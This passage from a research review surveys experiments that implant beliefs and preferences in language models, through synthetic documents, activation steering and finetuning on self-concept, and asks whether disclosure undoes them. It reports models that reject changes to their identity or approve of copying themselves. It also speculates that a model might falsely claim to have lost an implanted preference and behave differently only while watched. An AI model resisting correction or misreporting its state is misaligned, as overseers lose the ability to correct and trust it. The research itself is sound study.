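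Slocum and colleagues also explained synthetic document finetuning to the models. They trained some models on paraphrases of an article about the method before implanting the facts, and gave others the article in the prompt. Neither step weakened the false beliefs. They then put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened only the blatantly false beliefs, although a model asked about the documents could easily identify them as untrustworthy.

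These results may support the optimist in Byrnes's dialogue less strongly than they appear to. Unlike the cloud-watcher's desire, a belief that came from forged documents ought to end when its owner learns the truth, so the models may have kept their beliefs only because they are bad at applying the warning.

The warning was also vague. It came before a question about the false fact, but it didn't identify the fact or give the true version. When asked directly what false information they had recently learned, the models could seldom name it in a single answer. The results also don't show that the models believed the warning, and disclosure requires that they believe it.

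The beliefs also varied by task. A model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether the belief counted as surviving therefore depended on which task the researchers used.

### One model that believes whatever its prompt contains

Training a separate model for each false fact is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained one model to believe any claim placed between special markers in its prompt. They wrote documents about thousands of false facts and put each fact between the markers, ahead of the documents about it.

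The experiments mainly used Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than Llama 3.3 70B. The model counted as believing a fact only if it acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts that were not in its training data, the rate of belief was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model often acted on a false fact, but it usually cited the prompt as the source.

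The model's weights contain a general readiness to believe, and the prompt supplies the particular belief. In tests at the researchers' chosen learning rate, training did not make the model assert the false facts when the markers were absent. The belief depended on the markers, much as Mr. B.'s love of Johnny Cash depended on a charged battery.

Sutradhar and Roger then had a user ask the model whether it was sure and insist that authoritative references contradicted the belief. The belief held up better than an ordinary prompted belief, but not as well as one the researchers had separately trained into a model. However, the user never told the model that someone had planted the belief.

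A further round of training rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. This improved the results under pressure, but it could have taught the model only to stop mentioning the prompt, without making it believe the fact more firmly. To check, the researchers looked at which words the model's internal activity pointed towards as it answered. Words such as "false" and "wrong" rarely appeared, which suggests that the model wasn't rejecting the fact internally.

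### A request that nobody made

In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) implanted a belief without changing the model's weights or prompt. In one case, the prompt asked for a haiku about a cellphone. Ou had recorded the model's internal activity as it prepared to write about a quark, and added the part of that activity specific to quarks while the model processed the end of the cellphone request. Ou stopped adding it before the model began to write.

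Ou tested six open models with eight pairs of topics. When asked to copy out the request, the models gave the planted topic in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and topic pair. Four of the models produced haikus that Ou could score reliably, and 95 of their 96 haikus were about the planted topic.

Warnings in the prompt hardly helped:

| Warning | Haikus that included the planted topic | Haikus about the true topic alone |
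|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% |
| A statement of the true topic | 97% | 3% |
| A request to re-read the instructions | 90% | 4% |
| A remark that something is off | 90% | 4% |

The models' reasoning often attributed the contradiction to the user. R1-Qwen-7B's reasoning included an invented story about the user in 8% of cases after the vague remark and 46% after the warning that named the true topic. In one example, the user asked for a haiku about a blockchain. The model's reasoning included the line "they probably wanted blockchain but wrote mitochondria by mistake", but it still wrote about mitochondria.

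The warning that named the true topic wasn't too weak in itself, since the model obeyed it in 6 of 8 cases when Ou typed a request for the planted topic into the prompt, with no interference. In a smaller test, Ou told models "you have been modified", which is closer to a confession. They still wrote about the planted topic, though some checked their syllables more carefully.

The models' descriptions of their task poorly predicted what they did. Some warned models mentioned the true topic when they copied out the request, but in 83 of 90 such cases the haiku didn't follow that topic.

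In tests on R1-Qwen-7B, Ou planted instructions such as writing only in French. Asking the model whether it was sure had no effect, but stating the real request in the next message restored the right output. In its reasoning, however, the model treated the correction as the user changing their mind, so it did what the user wanted without learning that its earlier belief had been false. Ou reports one representative answer for each case, so they are illustrations more than measurements.

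The cloud-watcher is better able to understand a disclosure than these models were. They had to compare the warning with their own record of the request, and Ou had altered that record. The cloud-watcher's implant changed what she enjoys but left her able to understand what the man behind the mirror tells her. Ou's results therefore apply better to an agent that can't take in a disclosure than to one that takes it in and keeps the desire.

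### Whether noticing the interference removes its effect

The models in Ou's experiment showed no sign of noticing what had happened to them. Models also tend to miss changes to their written reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) showed four open models reasoning texts, half of which they had altered, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models did no better than chance unless they were warned that someone might have changed the text. Even with the warning, they usually did only modestly better than chance, including when the researchers had deleted the second half of the text.

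The models were also about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own, so they were probably looking for oddities in the text, not comparing it with a record of their own thoughts. Napa and colleagues didn't test whether a model that notices a change can disregard it.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers told Claude Opus 4.1 that they might inject "thoughts" into its internal activity. The model sometimes reported one and correctly named the concept. *Latent Introspection* (2026) puts the detection rate for Opus 4 and 4.1 at about 20%. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), however, raises the possibility that models in such cases respond to an irregularity and report it without representing their own state at all.

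Training can make detection much more reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report added signals and name the concept involved. After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of signals for concepts that weren't in its training, up from 7.9%. It named 71.2% of the concepts and raised no false alarms.

The researchers then asked five of the models factual questions while steering them towards a particular wrong answer. If awareness helped, the trained models should have given that answer less often than the originals. All five gave it more often:

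| Model | Steered to the wrong answer before detection training | After detection training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Under strong steering, the original models often produced gibberish, which didn't count as the targeted wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent. The training itself also did some damage, since even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23%. The results therefore don't show that knowing about the signal made it more powerful. Rivera and Africa suggest that the part of the processing that reports a signal doesn't affect the part that produces the answer. Similarly, a person can know that a drug is causing her good mood and still feel cheerful.

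Llama 3.3 70B is a partial exception. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked it to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, and steered it towards an unrelated topic throughout its answer. In 3.8% of answers it broke off, with a remark such as "Wait, I made a mistake!", and made a better second attempt. Instructing it to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised this to 14.8%. Without that instruction, four smaller models recovered in less than 1% of answers.

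Even a successful recovery could be incomplete. In the probability example, the model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down. Its second attempt was mostly about probability but brought in a law of optics for no apparent reason. The model could also correct itself without sensing the signal, by reading what it had just written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the same model an off-topic opening without steering, it corrected itself more often than under steering. But the steered model's later text stayed on topic better than rereading alone would explain, so something else seems to have helped.

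In these experiments, the interference was still present when the researchers measured its effect. This corresponds to telling the cloud-watcher about the implant but leaving it on.

### Beliefs about oneself

A belief about oneself can affect almost anything, whereas a belief about oven temperature matters only in baking. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, studied how far a belief about oneself spreads. They used short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone who believed she was worthless, unlovable or incapable, or who believed the opposite of one of these. They trained ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one belief at a time, using about 340 reactions for each.

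The models then answered a questionnaire about 96 situations, which covered matters the training had left out, such as how they explained events and what they would do next. They chose the reply that matched the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before, from a baseline of about 17%.

During training, the system prompt gave the model the role of an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. Without that role, or with the role of a helpful assistant, between 44% and 88% of the shift remained. This is expected from a change in the weights, but it also shows that much of the effect can depend on the setting.

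The training also affected behaviour on unrelated tasks. Wu and colleagues gave factual questions to models trained to think themselves incapable and to models trained to think the opposite. Both groups got about the same number right when they had to answer. When they could answer "I don't know", the "incapable" models did so 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both groups could answer. Models trained to think themselves worthless were less likely to state a need of their own. Training models to feel unlovable had no clear effect on their behaviour, so a shift on the questionnaire didn't always come with a matching change in behaviour.

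Nobody told these models how they had acquired their beliefs, and Wu and colleagues didn't test them with contrary evidence. But the study suggests that a disclosure test should measure more than the implanted attitude. A model might stop describing itself as incapable as soon as it learned about the training, but still decline to answer questions it could get right.

Training can also affect how a model responds to the prospect of being changed. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports on models finetuned on different descriptions of what they are. Some of them more often rejected changes to whatever they had learned to identify with, or more often approved of copying themselves. The models made these choices in hypothetical scenarios, and the researchers didn't test whether they would act on them. Still, if a model refuses to have an implanted preference removed, the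 refusal may have been implanted too. Philosophers raise the same worry about a person who approves of an implanted desire.

### Experiments on preferences

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) comes closest to testing an implanted preference. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, tend to answer differently. By varying the share of answers from each group, they could control how far a model leaned towards either one.

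They then tried five ways of shifting the leaning in Llama 3.1 8B. One was a prompt that told the model to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other group's answer. Another was further training on the other group's answers, which changes the weights. The table compares these two:

| Earlier training | Answers changed by the prompt | Answers changed by further training |
|---|---|---|
| Leaned the same way throughout | 1–14% | 20–28% |
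| Neutral at first, then leaned one way | 10–54% | 29–44% |
| Leaned one way, then the other | 2–6% | 35–83% |

The models in the last row, which is the most interesting for the cloud story, had acquired one leaning and then had it replaced by its opposite. Prompts could hardly move them from the new leaning, but further training toward the old one often moved them easily. This resembles the quick relearning of an extinguished desire, and suggests that training in the new leaning had covered up the old one without fully erasing it.

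The method of retraining mattered too. When Liu and colleagues trained the models to copy a roughly balanced set of answers, even those with extreme leanings became neutral, but when they used the same kind of set to train models to prefer one answer over another, the original leaning mostly stayed. Smaller models trained on a biased model's answers to maths and general knowledge questions also picked up some of its opinions, although the training data contained no opinion questions.

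A tendency to favor one survey answer is not quite a desire, since nothing shows that the model would give anything up for it. More importantly, the prompt included an instruction about which answer to choose, but not the fact that somebody had trained the model to prefer the other one.

According to *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) also instilled preferences in models, then used further training to improve how well the models reported them. This work concerns whether a model can describe an implanted preference, not whether the preference lasts after the model is told where it came from.

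Telling a model where an answer came from can affect whether it keeps that answer within a conversation. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025) reports that a model tends to stick to an earlier answer if it can see that the answer was its own. When the researchers attributed the answer to another model, this tendency disappeared. The model then changed its mind 33.2% of the time when it could see the answer and 31.3% when it couldn't, an insignificant difference. But a model may drop an answer it gave moments ago much more easily than a preference that training has put into its weights.

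Models can also be wrong about what they prefer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) asked fifteen models to choose the better of two responses, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Many probably noticed the switch just by checking the conversation. When DeepSeek-R1 gave its choice without reasons, leaving it less text to check, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open pressure was more effective, with thirteen models giving up a preference at a median rate of 91.4%.

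If a model is told that its fondness for clouds was implanted and replies that the fondness has gone, it may only be agreeing with the person who told it. Researchers running the missing experiment would therefore need to offer it real choices before and after the disclosure, such as between a task about clouds and a task about something else. As with people, they should also give the same news to a model without the implanted preference. They would also have to repeat the choices in a new conversation that didn't mention the disclosure, to see whether the preference returned.

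A model might also have a motive to misreport whether the implanted preference lasted. It could treat the disclosure as a sign that more training is coming. If it wanted to keep the preference, it might claim to have lost it, and make choices that fit that claim for as long as it thought anyone was checking.
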